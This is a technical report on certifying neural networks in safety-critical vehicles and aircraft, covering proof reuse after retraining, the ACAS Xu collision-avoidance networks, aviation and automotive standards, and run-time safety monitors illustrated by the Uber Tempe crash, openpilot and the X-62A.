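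Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, reused proofs for networks compressed by rounding or removing weights, which made verification up to 4.1 times faster. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, extended the idea to other updates, including fine-tuning, that change a network's weights but not its structure.

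Ugare and colleagues verify networks containing units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. The verifier calculates a rough bound on the network's output. If the bound is too loose to prove the claim, the verifier picks a unit and treats its negative and positive cases separately, repeating as needed to build a tree of cases. For the new network, the researchers keep the old network's tree, remove the splits that helped little, and start the proof from what remains. In a small example with four such units, the new proof needed nine bound calculations from scratch and three when it started from this tree. The verifier still calculates the bounds with the new weights, so a poor choice of tree wastes time but can't lead to a false proof.

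The average speed-up was 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with a maximum of 43 times. These are small problems compared with SMIRK. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 hidden units each, and the classifiers work on standard datasets of images 28 or 32 pixels across, whereas SMIRK's camera images measure 752 by 480. In the worst case, each extra unit the verifier must split doubles the work, so a 2.4-fold speed-up allows little more than one extra split in the same time.

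More recent work hasn't closed this gap. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes this kind of reuse as requiring the same structure and similar weights. Fine-tuning SMIRK's detector might meet that condition, but retraining it from random weights probably wouldn't. Two other papers reuse work between different questions about the same network, so they don't help after retraining. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) carries over combinations of cases that the verifier has already ruled out, and gives conditions under which this is valid. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that careless reuse can slow verification down. Their method, which skips reuse where it is unlikely to help, was on average 1.3 times faster than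 an earlier reuse technique.

Even a fast verifier can only prove claims that are stated precisely. Engineers can write a formula for a small change in brightness, but not for every way a pedestrian on a village street might look. For SMIRK, reused proofs could at best support claims about small disturbances to particular images, and evidence that it detects villagers would still have to come from tests.

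### What the standards require after a change

Safety engineers traditionally change a critical system as little as possible and document each change. Terrosi (2022) points out in *Impact of machine learning on safety monitors* that machine learning encourages frequent changes without documentation that would directly help to verify them. According to a review led by Cârlan, ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics, and UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, still require the traditional procedure of a change impact analysis followed by a matching update of the safety case. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance specific to AI in road vehicles, including on data and on safety measures after release.

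The team would therefore have to do the tracing for the village update before releasing the new detector. *The Need for Location-based Machine Learning Models for Level 5* gives the same interpretation of ISO 26262 and of ISO 21448, which covers hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough.

Using different models in different places, as that paper's title suggests, could also reduce rework. If the team trained a second detector for villages and left the first unchanged, the country-road test results would remain valid. The safety case would then need a new claim that the car always selects the right detector, with evidence from the places where a country road becomes a village street.

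## Aircraft collision avoidance: from written rules to neural networks

The aircraft networks on which Ugare and colleagues tested proof reuse came from research on collision avoidance for drones. TCAS II, the collision avoidance system on today's airliners, follows written rules. ACAS X, its designated successor, looks up its advice in a computer-generated table. Researchers then tried compressing the table for ACAS Xu, the drone version, into neural networks.

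Those networks were research prototypes, and no aircraft depends on them. But they have only a few inputs, so researchers have proved far more about them than anyone could prove about a pedestrian detector.

### TCAS II's written rules

About once a second, TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) measures the distance to nearby aircraft by radio and receives their altitude. Its main test divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left before the aircraft meet. At cruising altitude, a result below about 35 seconds triggers an instruction to climb or descend if the vertical gap is also too small. Two jets 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 32 seconds left, so they meet the time condition. The software estimates how much separation a climb or a descent would produce and picks the better one. It also coordinates with the other aircraft so that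 one climbs while the other descends.

People wrote these rules, so an assessor can trace the 35-second threshold from a requirement to a line of code and test values just above and below it. Simulations and decades of airline service provide further evidence. But a threshold that gives enough warning in the worst encounters also causes alerts in many harmless ones, and engineers have to balance timely warnings against unnecessary alerts by hand.

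### ACAS X's calculated table

The designers of ACAS X specify what the system should avoid, and a computer works out when to alert. They give a near-collision a high cost, and alerts and changes of direction lower costs. They also supply a model of how aircraft are likely to move. The computer then works backwards from the last moments of an encounter, using a method called dynamic programming:

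Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the expected total cost of giving advice a in situation s. Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and the minimum is the expected total cost of the best advice in s′.

Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert a penalty of 0.01. If staying on course has a 3% risk of a near-collision and turning has a 0.5% risk, the expected penalty is 0.03 for staying and 0.015 (0.01 + 0.005) for turning, so the table's entry is a turn alert. If the risks are 1% and 0.2%, the expected penalties are 0.01 for staying and 0.012 for turning, so the entry is no alert. The alert threshold was never written as a rule but follows from the penalties and probabilities.

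An assessor of ACAS X therefore can't trace an alert to a written alerting rule. TCAS II's service record is also only weak evidence for ACAS X, because the new logic alerts at different moments. But the assessor can question the costs and the motion model directly, and because the table is finite, a program can check every entry against the calculation. Engineers have also run simulations and flight tests, including a 2014 test of ACAS Xu on a NASA aircraft. The main new assumption is that the motion model is realistic. If it isn't, the table's advice can be wrong even when every entry matches the calculation.

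### Compressing the table

The ACAS Xu table for horizontal manoeuvres has seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, known as the intruder
- the direction of the intruder relative to the drone's heading
- the difference between their headings
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two lose vertical separation
- the previous advice

It scores five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), and weak or strong turns to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3.

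The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned it by a factor of 180, leaving 120 million situations with five scores each. At 4 bytes per score, that is 2.4 GB, which is still too large for older certified aircraft computers. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive, so a group at Stanford and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory proposed in 2016 to store the table as a neural network. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a network that needs 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the space.

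The network's best advice matched the table's in about 98% of situations. The remaining 2% is 2.4 million situations, but not all of these mismatches are errors. The table uses its nearest entry for situations that fall between grid points, where the network's smoother output is sometimes better. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near-collision was 0.0127% with the network and 0.0155% with the table.

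This network took 50 times as long to run as the table. Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and range of times to losing vertical separation. The first set ran fast enough, but its near-collision probability was 25% higher than that of an updated table. They found two problems:

- The table contained a sudden jump in its scores. When an alert was in progress and the aircraft were still due to pass within 4,000 ft, it applied a large penalty to "clear of conflict". The networks reproduced this jump badly, and the effort of fitting it could make them less accurate elsewhere. Julian and colleagues took the penalty out of the training data and had ordinary code apply it afterwards.
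- Other software adjusted the table's scores before choosing the advice, for example to stop a strong turn from ending too early. The networks' training had widened the gap between the best score and the next best, so the same adjustments often no longer changed the choice.

The second problem came from an assumption in the neighbouring component that adjusts the scores. Suppose the table scores a weak turn at 10 and a strong turn at 9, and the adjustment subtracts 2 from the weak turn. The strong turn then ranks first, 9 to 8. If a network scores the weak turn at 11 and the strong turn at 8, the weak turn still ranks first after the same adjustment, 9 to 8. Both versions scored the weak turn higher before the adjustment, so comparing their unadjusted advice would have shown no difference.

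Julian and colleagues retrained the networks using the adjusted advice as the target. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near-collision probability of 0.01451%, against 0.01472% for the table. If every encounter counted equally, that would be about 1,451 near-collisions against 1,472, a difference that chance could easily explain. The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often, in 3.1% of encounters compared with 2.7% for the table. These results support the claim that the networks are about as safe as the table on average, but they don't rule out bad advice in a particular encounter.

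The compression also made it harder to limit the effects of a change, for the reasons Sculley and colleagues gave. When Julian and colleagues removed connections from their large network, its advice changed in places scattered across the range of inputs.

### Proofs about single outputs

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a verifier of the same name, meant to replace some of the lost assurance with proofs. The verifier turns a network into a set of equations and searches for an input that violates a stated property. If no such input exists, the property holds even between the table's grid points.

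Each of the 45 networks has 300 hidden units. Treating the negative and positive cases of every unit separately would mean up to 2^300 combinations per network, or about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex splits a unit into these two cases only when it has to, and for every property, the average number of nested splits was at most 69.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved on 41, no answer on 4 |
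| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | Proved on 1, false on 35 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved on all |
| The advice is consistent within a particular region, such as "strong right" for a nearby intruder approaching from the left (four properties) | 1 for each | Proved |
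| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The last result showed a real disagreement with the table. Simulations had also found it, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. They judged the 35 failures in the second row acceptable because the networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. That may be right, but they decided this after the test had failed. A safety case would need to explain why repeated advice is harmless in those situations, because otherwise the same argument could excuse any inconvenient result.

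The proofs also have a technical gap, because Reluplex uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this doesn't fully guarantee a correct answer. The method was also slow, taking more than four and a half days of computing time to check the first property across the networks. Later research, such as *MUC-G4* (2025), uses these networks to test ways of speeding up new proofs after a network changes.

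### Checking a whole encounter

Even a proof about every output wouldn't show that the drone avoids collisions. Suppose a drone and an intruder are 10,000 ft apart at the same height, flying straight toward each other at 250 ft per second each. They will meet in 20 seconds. A proof guarantees that the network advises a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead.

If the network advises a steady weak left turn, the drone moves about 1,280 ft sideways in those 20 seconds and the aircraft pass safely. But if it alternates every second between weak left and weak right, the drone's heading wobbles by 1.5 degrees and it moves only about 65 ft. Researchers count less than 500 ft, with no vertical separation, as a near-collision. While the intruder is directly ahead, every output is a turn, as the property requires, but the property doesn't require successive turns to move the drone far enough to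 avoid the intruder.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the networks together with the aircraft's motion. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. These assumptions favor the system, so if it still fails, sensor noise or a slow response can't be the cause.

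The method works backwards from near-collisions. It divides all possible near-collisions into about 1.3 million groups and calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. It keeps only the positions from which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the near-collision, then repeats the calculation from those positions. If every group eventually runs out of such positions, the system is safe. If the positions traced back from any group reach a starting point beyond the system's range of about 60,760 ft, an encounter can begin normally and end in a near-collision.

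To make the number of cases manageable, Bak and Tran round positions, speeds and headings before feeding them to the networks. They then replay any failure on the original networks without rounding. This usually produced a real failure in less than a minute.

In the most worrying encounter, a drone was flying at 114 ft per second (68 knots) and a jet was approaching from behind at 1,100 ft per second (652 knots). If the drone had continued straight ahead, the jet would have passed about 4,300 ft away. Instead, the networks advised a right turn when the jet was about 54,500 ft away, and kept the drone turning right. After 54 seconds, the drone had turned almost 90 degrees, back into the jet's path, and the two aircraft were 254 ft apart.

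In another encounter, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment, the intruder's direction passed directly behind the drone, where the angle to it jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values mean the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the failure. No test of a single output would catch the problem, since a right turn can be reasonable advice in that position.

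These encounters are rare. When Bak and Tran simulated random encounters at equal height, they found about 17 near-collisions in each batch of 1.5 million. Their result is consistent with the good averages that Julian and colleagues reported, because a system can cause some collisions while preventing many more. But the average can't show which conditions to avoid, and the random simulations missed some of the most extreme cases. In 150 million runs at equal height, no near-collision involved an intruder slower than 928 ft per second, but the backward search found one at 390 ft per second.

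Bak and Tran proved that networks with rounded inputs were safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft per second. That is at least 592 knots, which is far faster than most drones fly. At 964 ft per second, they again found a failure in the original networks.

It is unclear how much of this the compression caused. Bak and Tran tested only the networks, and some failures may come from the table's own advice. In one encounter, the networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the drone was too slow to escape, so the table might have done no better. Anyone claiming that the networks are a safe replacement should replay the same encounters with the table to separate its errors from those the networks introduced.

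### Keeping part of the table

Beyond its use in the proof, rounding the inputs leaves the network with a finite number of possible inputs, so it behaves like a large table. Engineers can run it on every input and list the results. Bak and Tran suggest that this could make certification easier, usually with a small loss in performance.

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021) combine a neural network with parts of the original table. They divide the range of inputs into small regions and try to prove that the network's advice in each region agrees with the table's. The drone uses the network in regions where the proof succeeds and the original table in the rest. A separate check selects between the two during flight.

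The amount of memory saved depends on how often the proof fails. If the drone had to keep 4% of the 2.4 GB table, it would need 96 MB, plus a few megabytes for the networks, which would fit within the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues considered small enough for older aircraft computers. If it had to keep 10%, it would need 240 MB for the table alone, and the design would not save enough memory.

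This hybrid preserves more of the old safety case than compression alone does. Engineers now have to show that the network agrees with the table, and evidence about the table's advice then supports the whole system. But the hybrid repeats the table's mistakes. If the table would turn a slow drone into the path of a jet, a network proven to agree with it will too. After any retraining, engineers have to repeat the proofs and work out again which parts of the table to keep.

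### Why full test coverage means little

Software on certified aircraft normally follows DO-178C, a standard published in 2011. The standard requires more evidence when a failure would be more serious, from Level E for software with no effect on safety up to Level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic. At the higher levels, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to the requirements. They derive tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code's structure those tests exercise. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there.

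Level C requires the tests to run every statement. Level B also requires every decision to come out both ways, and Level A requires tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself. Take a rule that alerts if an intruder is less than 35 seconds away and less than 700 ft above or below. Three tests satisfy Level A:

| Time | Vertical gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 500 ft | Alert |
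| 40 seconds | 500 ft | No alert |
| 30 seconds | 800 ft | No alert |

If a programmer had left out the vertical condition, the third test would fail. The code is structured like the behaviour, so tests that cover the code also give some evidence about the behaviour.

The code that runs a neural network is mostly a few loops. For each unit, it multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The only decision that depends on the encounter is whether the total is negative. A single test encounter will almost certainly produce negative totals in some of the 300 units and positive totals in others, so it will run every statement and take both outcomes of that decision. Because the decision has only one condition, this is full coverage even by Level A's measure.

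If all the weights were replaced with random numbers, the advice would be useless, but the code would be unchanged and one test would still achieve full coverage. This is because the weights determine the behaviour, and coverage measures only the code that reads them.

ACAS X's lookup table had already weakened code coverage as evidence, since a few tests also cover the code that looks up an entry. But each entry is the score for one piece of advice in one situation, and engineers can check it against the calculation that produced it. A single weight in a neural network affects the advice in many situations, and no requirement specifies what its value should be.

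Trying to cover combinations of active units instead doesn't solve the problem, because there can be up to 2^300 combinations, and two encounters that activate the same units can still need different advice. Engineers should still measure coverage because doing so can reveal mistakes in the code that runs the network, but they need other evidence for what the network has learned.

Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, formed a joint committee on this problem in 2019. The committee set out its concerns in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021). A later presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), describes how the details of a learned model don't trace directly to what the aircraft needs, a gap like the one Kuwajima and colleagues found in cars.

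### Learning assurance

EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, replaces this missing evidence with what it calls "learning assurance". DO-178C controls how people turn requirements into code, and learning assurance similarly controls how they turn data into a model. EASA published the current guidance, Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, in March 2024.

The developer first defines what the model should do and the conditions in which it will operate. The developer then sets requirements for the data and provides evidence that the data are correct and represent those conditions. After training, the developer has to show that the model performs well on new inputs and that small disturbances don't cause large errors. Engineers then check the version that will run on the aircraft, because converting a trained model for different hardware can change its output. In a paper for a conference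 of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists performance monitoring and configuration control, which records exactly which version is in use.

Some of this would be unusually easy for the ACAS Xu networks, because the table provides 120 million training examples with known answers across the whole input range, so nobody has to collect or label images. Justifying the operating conditions would be harder. The failures Bak and Tran found depend heavily on speed, and a safety case that treats all drones flying at 100 to 1,200 ft per second alike would hide this. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies EASA's guidance to PyCASX, another collision avoidance system that uses neural-network compression. It describes the operating conditions in finer detail than earlier descriptions for the same use, which makes it easier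 to see where evidence is missing.

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a full development standard (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE). It treats a model and the data processing it needs as one unit, the machine learning constituent. Engineers define requirements for this unit in the ordinary system design, then follow the new standard inside the unit and existing standards outside it. A change impact analysis can therefore start from a clear boundary, although the effects of a change can cross it, as Julian and colleagues' problem with adjusted scores shows.

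The presentation describes machine learning safety as meeting set performance thresholds and accepting some error. This is a weaker claim than being able to trace every line of code to a requirement, but it is probably the right one, because a developer who has measured a 2% disagreement between a network and its target can't honestly claim that the network contains no design errors.

The first edition also limits such claims to models that learn from examples with known answers and stay fixed in use, at Level C or below. It leaves out human factors and information security. TCAS II's software generally has to meet Level B, so a network that took over the same job on an airliner would probably fall outside the standard. Learned components are therefore likely to be used in less critical systems first.

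None of the new documents was a binding rule by late 2026, as far as their public status shows.

| Document | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Development of aircraft software | In use |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance for learned systems that assist people or work with them | Published March 2024; not definitive guidance |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Adds advanced automation, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Proposed June 3, 2026; comments closed August 12 |
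| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposed November 10, 2025 |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Development standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems | Planned for June 2026; publication unconfirmed |

EASA (2026) describes Issue 03 as the last concept paper in its current plan, after which it will consolidate the guidance. The specifications in NPA 2025-07 respond to the EU's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), a second proposal was due in 2026. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* explains that this proposal would connect the specifications to existing aviation rules. Until then, developers have to agree with EASA on the evidence for each project, and they can use the concept paper to see early what the agency may ask for.

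The SAE and EUROCAE committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot in 2025 and warned that its schedule could change. EUROCAE lists mid-2027 as the date for the standard's supporting information and for a study of how reinforcement learning would fit into the standard.

### Retraining as a design change

Aviation rules cover changes to an approved design. In Europe, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operating characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Otherwise it is major and needs a more demanding approval. Retraining a neural network has no separate category, so it is also classified by its effects.

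SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software, which is either correct and qualified or neither. Under this principle, a retrained model is new software, even if it has the same structure and file name. Its developer can't rely on the old version's qualification and has to show again that the model meets its requirements.

Because ACAS Xu is split into 45 networks, a developer could limit how many proofs must be repeated after retraining. Katz and colleagues found the disagreement with the table in one network. Retraining only that network would leave the other 44 unchanged, so proofs about their individual outputs would still hold. Proofs about the retrained network would no longer apply. Neither would results for any whole encounter that might use it, because the system switches between networks as the advice and the time to losing vertical separation change.

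Engineers can also compare the old and new versions much more thoroughly than they could for a camera system. The large network took 0.6 milliseconds per calculation on a modern computer, and the small ones are about 50 times faster, so one computer could run small networks on all 120 million situations in the table in about 24 minutes. This would show every grid point where the advice changed, but engineers would still need proofs for the inputs in between.

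A change can be major even if the list is short. In the encounter with the jet, the first right turn started a sequence that ended in a near-collision, and changing one such advisory could make an encounter safe or dangerous. The developer should therefore rerun whole encounters before classifying the change. I expect most retraining of a collision avoidance system to count as major unless the developer can show that the advice stays the same.

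### Fixed models and models that keep learning

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use, in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods of approval and doesn't set certification requirements.

A learned model can go through the same basic steps as other aircraft software. Engineers train it on the ground, freeze it, collect evidence about that version and install it. The evidence may be weaker than for written rules, but it clearly applies to the installed version.

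A model that keeps learning in service has no fixed version to verify. Suppose a drone adjusted its collision avoidance networks after every encounter. A proof about the networks' weights might no longer apply after the next encounter. Two drones that started with identical software would soon give different advice, so the flight record of one would become weaker evidence about the other. Engineers would have to show that no sequence of encounters could lead the networks to give dangerous advice, or rely on separate limits that hold whatever the networks advise.

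The first edition of ARP6983 / ED-324 avoids this problem by excluding models that learn in service. EASA's first proposal takes a similar position, according to Halldale. This restriction has little downside in collision avoidance, because the physics doesn't change from month to month and developers can collect new encounters and retrain models on the ground.

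## Fixed safeguards around changing software: Uber, openpilot and the X-62A

A separate limit on what a component can do may keep working however often engineers retrain the component. Safety claims based on such a limit then need little new evidence after an update, because they don't depend on the model. Uber switched off such a safeguard in its self-driving test cars, and in 2018 one of the cars killed a pedestrian. The teams behind openpilot, a driver-assistance system, and the X-62A, a US Air Force test jet, kept their safeguards while changing the learned software many times.

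### A simple check on a complex controller

In the general design, a complex controller such as a neural network runs the system, and a simple monitor checks whether the system is about to become unsafe. If it is, a simple fallback corrects the controller's command or takes over. Engineers can verify the monitor and the fallback thoroughly because both are small. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design in 2001 as using simplicity to control complexity, and the aircraft standard ASTM F3269 gives methods for applying it. The drone system that falls back on its original collision avoidance table is similar.

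Aerospace engineers call the design run-time assurance. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes three types. A filter makes small corrections to the controller's commands. A switch substitutes a planned safety manoeuvre, then returns control. A latched system keeps control for longer, until the aircraft meets set conditions.

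Suppose a drone must stay above 100 m. Its controller never descends faster than 10 m/s, and the fallback needs half a second to react and can then slow the descent by 5 m/s every second. The drone drops 5 m during the delay and another 10 m while slowing, so the monitor has to trigger the fallback at 115 m. Engineers can prove this without knowing anything else about the controller.

The proof still has three conditions:

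- The monitor must sense the hazard itself. If it gets the drone's height from the same network that steers, one wrong estimate defeats both.
- The fallback must have time to act, so the engineers need to know its delay and its braking power.
- The trigger must not depend on the old controller's habits. If a retrained controller dives at 20 m/s, the drone needs 50 m to level out, and a monitor that still waits until 115 m will act too late. A monitor that calculates its trigger height from the current speed avoids this problem.

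### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on March 18, 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division was testing hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph, and she was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any pedestrian crossing. An employee in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

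| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
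| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors had detected the pedestrian early enough. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was moving across the road. It also couldn't assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a marked crossing. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing this, and their training included it.

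The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. To keep false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres, Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to respond. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision completely. Braking could no longer do that, so with 0.2 seconds left the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator, whose phone was streaming a video, had looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

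Removing the delay would not have helped much on its own. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the second limit to 20 m/s² per second, which would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph. Engineers chose these limits and the delay and wrote them into the software, so the crash was not simply a failure of a learned component.

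### The braking system that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, City Safety, which could detect pedestrians. It worked when a person drove the car but was switched off whenever Uber's software took over. Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so either system could misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for choosing between braking commands from two sources.

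Uber and Volvo later solved both problems. When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, nine months after the crash, its radars used a different frequency. The companies had also settled when each system took priority, and City Safety stayed on.

Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded in Tempe, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

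Volvo stood to benefit from this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which City Safety was supposed to handle pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the scene on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. So City Safety would probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe.

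Leaving City Safety on would not have been enough, even without the radar problem. Volvo designed it for a human driver, and it brakes if the driver doesn't respond to a warning by braking or steering away. Constant small steering corrections by the self-driving software might register as a driver's response and keep City Safety from braking. The NTSB reports no such conflict, but engineers would have to rule it out before counting City Safety as a safeguard for a self-driving car.

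Uber had weakened another safeguard about five months before the crash, when it cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. The second employee had recorded unusual events and could also have noticed a hazard or a distracted colleague. A tablet made the recording easier, so Uber added that job to the duties of the operator in the driver's seat. That decision, the one-second delay and the loss of City Safety all made the car more dependent on one person's attention. An assessor who looked at each change separately could have accepted all three by assuming that the operator would be alert.

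The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight contributed. It also found that Uber had removed a layer of protection by disabling City Safety without replacing all of its functions.

Uber later ran its September 2018 software on a simulation of the crash. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. The test covered only one scene, which the developers already knew, and the next retraining could undo the improvement. If that happened, City Safety could still brake in such a scene.

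However, how often a safeguard succeeds can depend on the model. As with the voting models that Sculley and colleagues described, the result depends on which mistakes remain. Suppose an emergency braking system prevents 90% of collisions with people who cross in plain view, but only 30% with people who step out from behind parked cars. An old version of the driving software makes ten dangerous mistakes a year, nine in plain view and one beside parked cars. On average, 1.6 of them end in a collision. A new version makes only five, one in plain view and four beside parked cars, yet 2.9 of them end in a collision. The number of mistakes has halved and the number of collisions has almost doubled, although the braking system has not changed. Engineers therefore need to test a safeguard against the mistakes the new version makes.

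### openpilot's limits on steering and speed

A limit on every command avoids that problem because it applies whichever mistake produced the command. comma.ai's openpilot uses such limits. It keeps an ordinary car in its lane and controls its speed, while the driver stays responsible. comma.ai changes the driving model from one release to the next, but a much smaller hand-written program checks the commands before they reach the car. This program runs on the panda, a separate device that connects openpilot to the car's electronics.

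comma.ai's documentation page *Safety* gives two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains how the panda enforces the first, using a variable that determines whether it may pass commands to the car.

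| Rule | What it prevents | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Commands pass only after the driver turns on cruise control | openpilot starting to drive on its own | Use on an unsuitable road |
| The brake pedal cancels control at once | openpilot working against a driver who brakes | A driver who hasn't noticed the danger |
| Steering commands have a maximum; 0.9 seconds at that maximum moves the car 1 m sideways | A more violent swerve | A gentle drift out of the lane |
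| Acceleration and braking commands have maximums | A sudden surge or needless full braking | Failing to slow for a stopped car |

openpilot also steers with commands that the carmaker designed for driver assistance, so the carmaker's own limits provide another layer.

A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side. At 30 m/s, if the car points 0.6 degrees away from the direction of the lane, it crosses the line after 2.7 seconds. That angle takes only slight steering, so the commands pass every check in the safety code, which compares them with fixed limits and has no information about where the lane is. A claim that openpilot stays in its lane therefore depends on the model, and developers have to test that claim again for each release. comma.ai runs tests in simulation, on the hardware and in vehicles before releasing new software.

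At the maximum steering the limit allows, the same car would reach the line in about 0.8 seconds. A driver with both hands on the wheel might correct the steering in time, but one who has looked away probably won't.

In its analysis of the Tempe crash, the NTSB cited research showing that people become worse at noticing an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer. If a new openpilot model makes fewer mistakes, drivers may therefore watch the road less. The claim that a driver can react in time may then no longer hold, even though the limit on how fast the car can swerve is unchanged. openpilot includes a driver-monitoring feature for this reason, and comma.ai calls alertness "necessary, but not sufficient" for safe use.

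Because openpilot's code is public, other people release modified versions. comma.ai forbids them to weaken driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering and acceleration. Anyone who changes the safety code must keep the full set of safety tests, add tests for the changes and pass them all. They also can't use the openpilot trademark. Someone who changes only the driving model doesn't have to repeat the work on the safety code. This is a sensible boundary for a change impact analysis of the two main requirements, as long as nobody treats those requirements as a complete safety case.

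### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force uses to imitate other aircraft and test new control software. *VISTA NF-16D Programmable Display System Development* (Bailey and Landers, 1998) describes the original safety argument. The pilot in front flies the aircraft through the experimental software, and because a safety pilot in the back can take over at any time, engineers could test new software without first verifying it extensively. Calspan's *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* (2005) gives the same argument and adds that an automatic monitor with fourfold redundancy backed up the safety pilot.

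This argument doesn't depend on what kind of software flies the aircraft, so it could also cover AI. In 2022 the Air Force and DARPA, the US defence research agency, installed learned agents on the X-62A. They kept its "safety trips", which engineers had proved in the late 1990s and which monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the jet approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, found the trips "disconcerting" but said they protected the aircraft very well. Hobbs and colleagues add that the system confines experiments to part of the F-16's normal flying range, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover.

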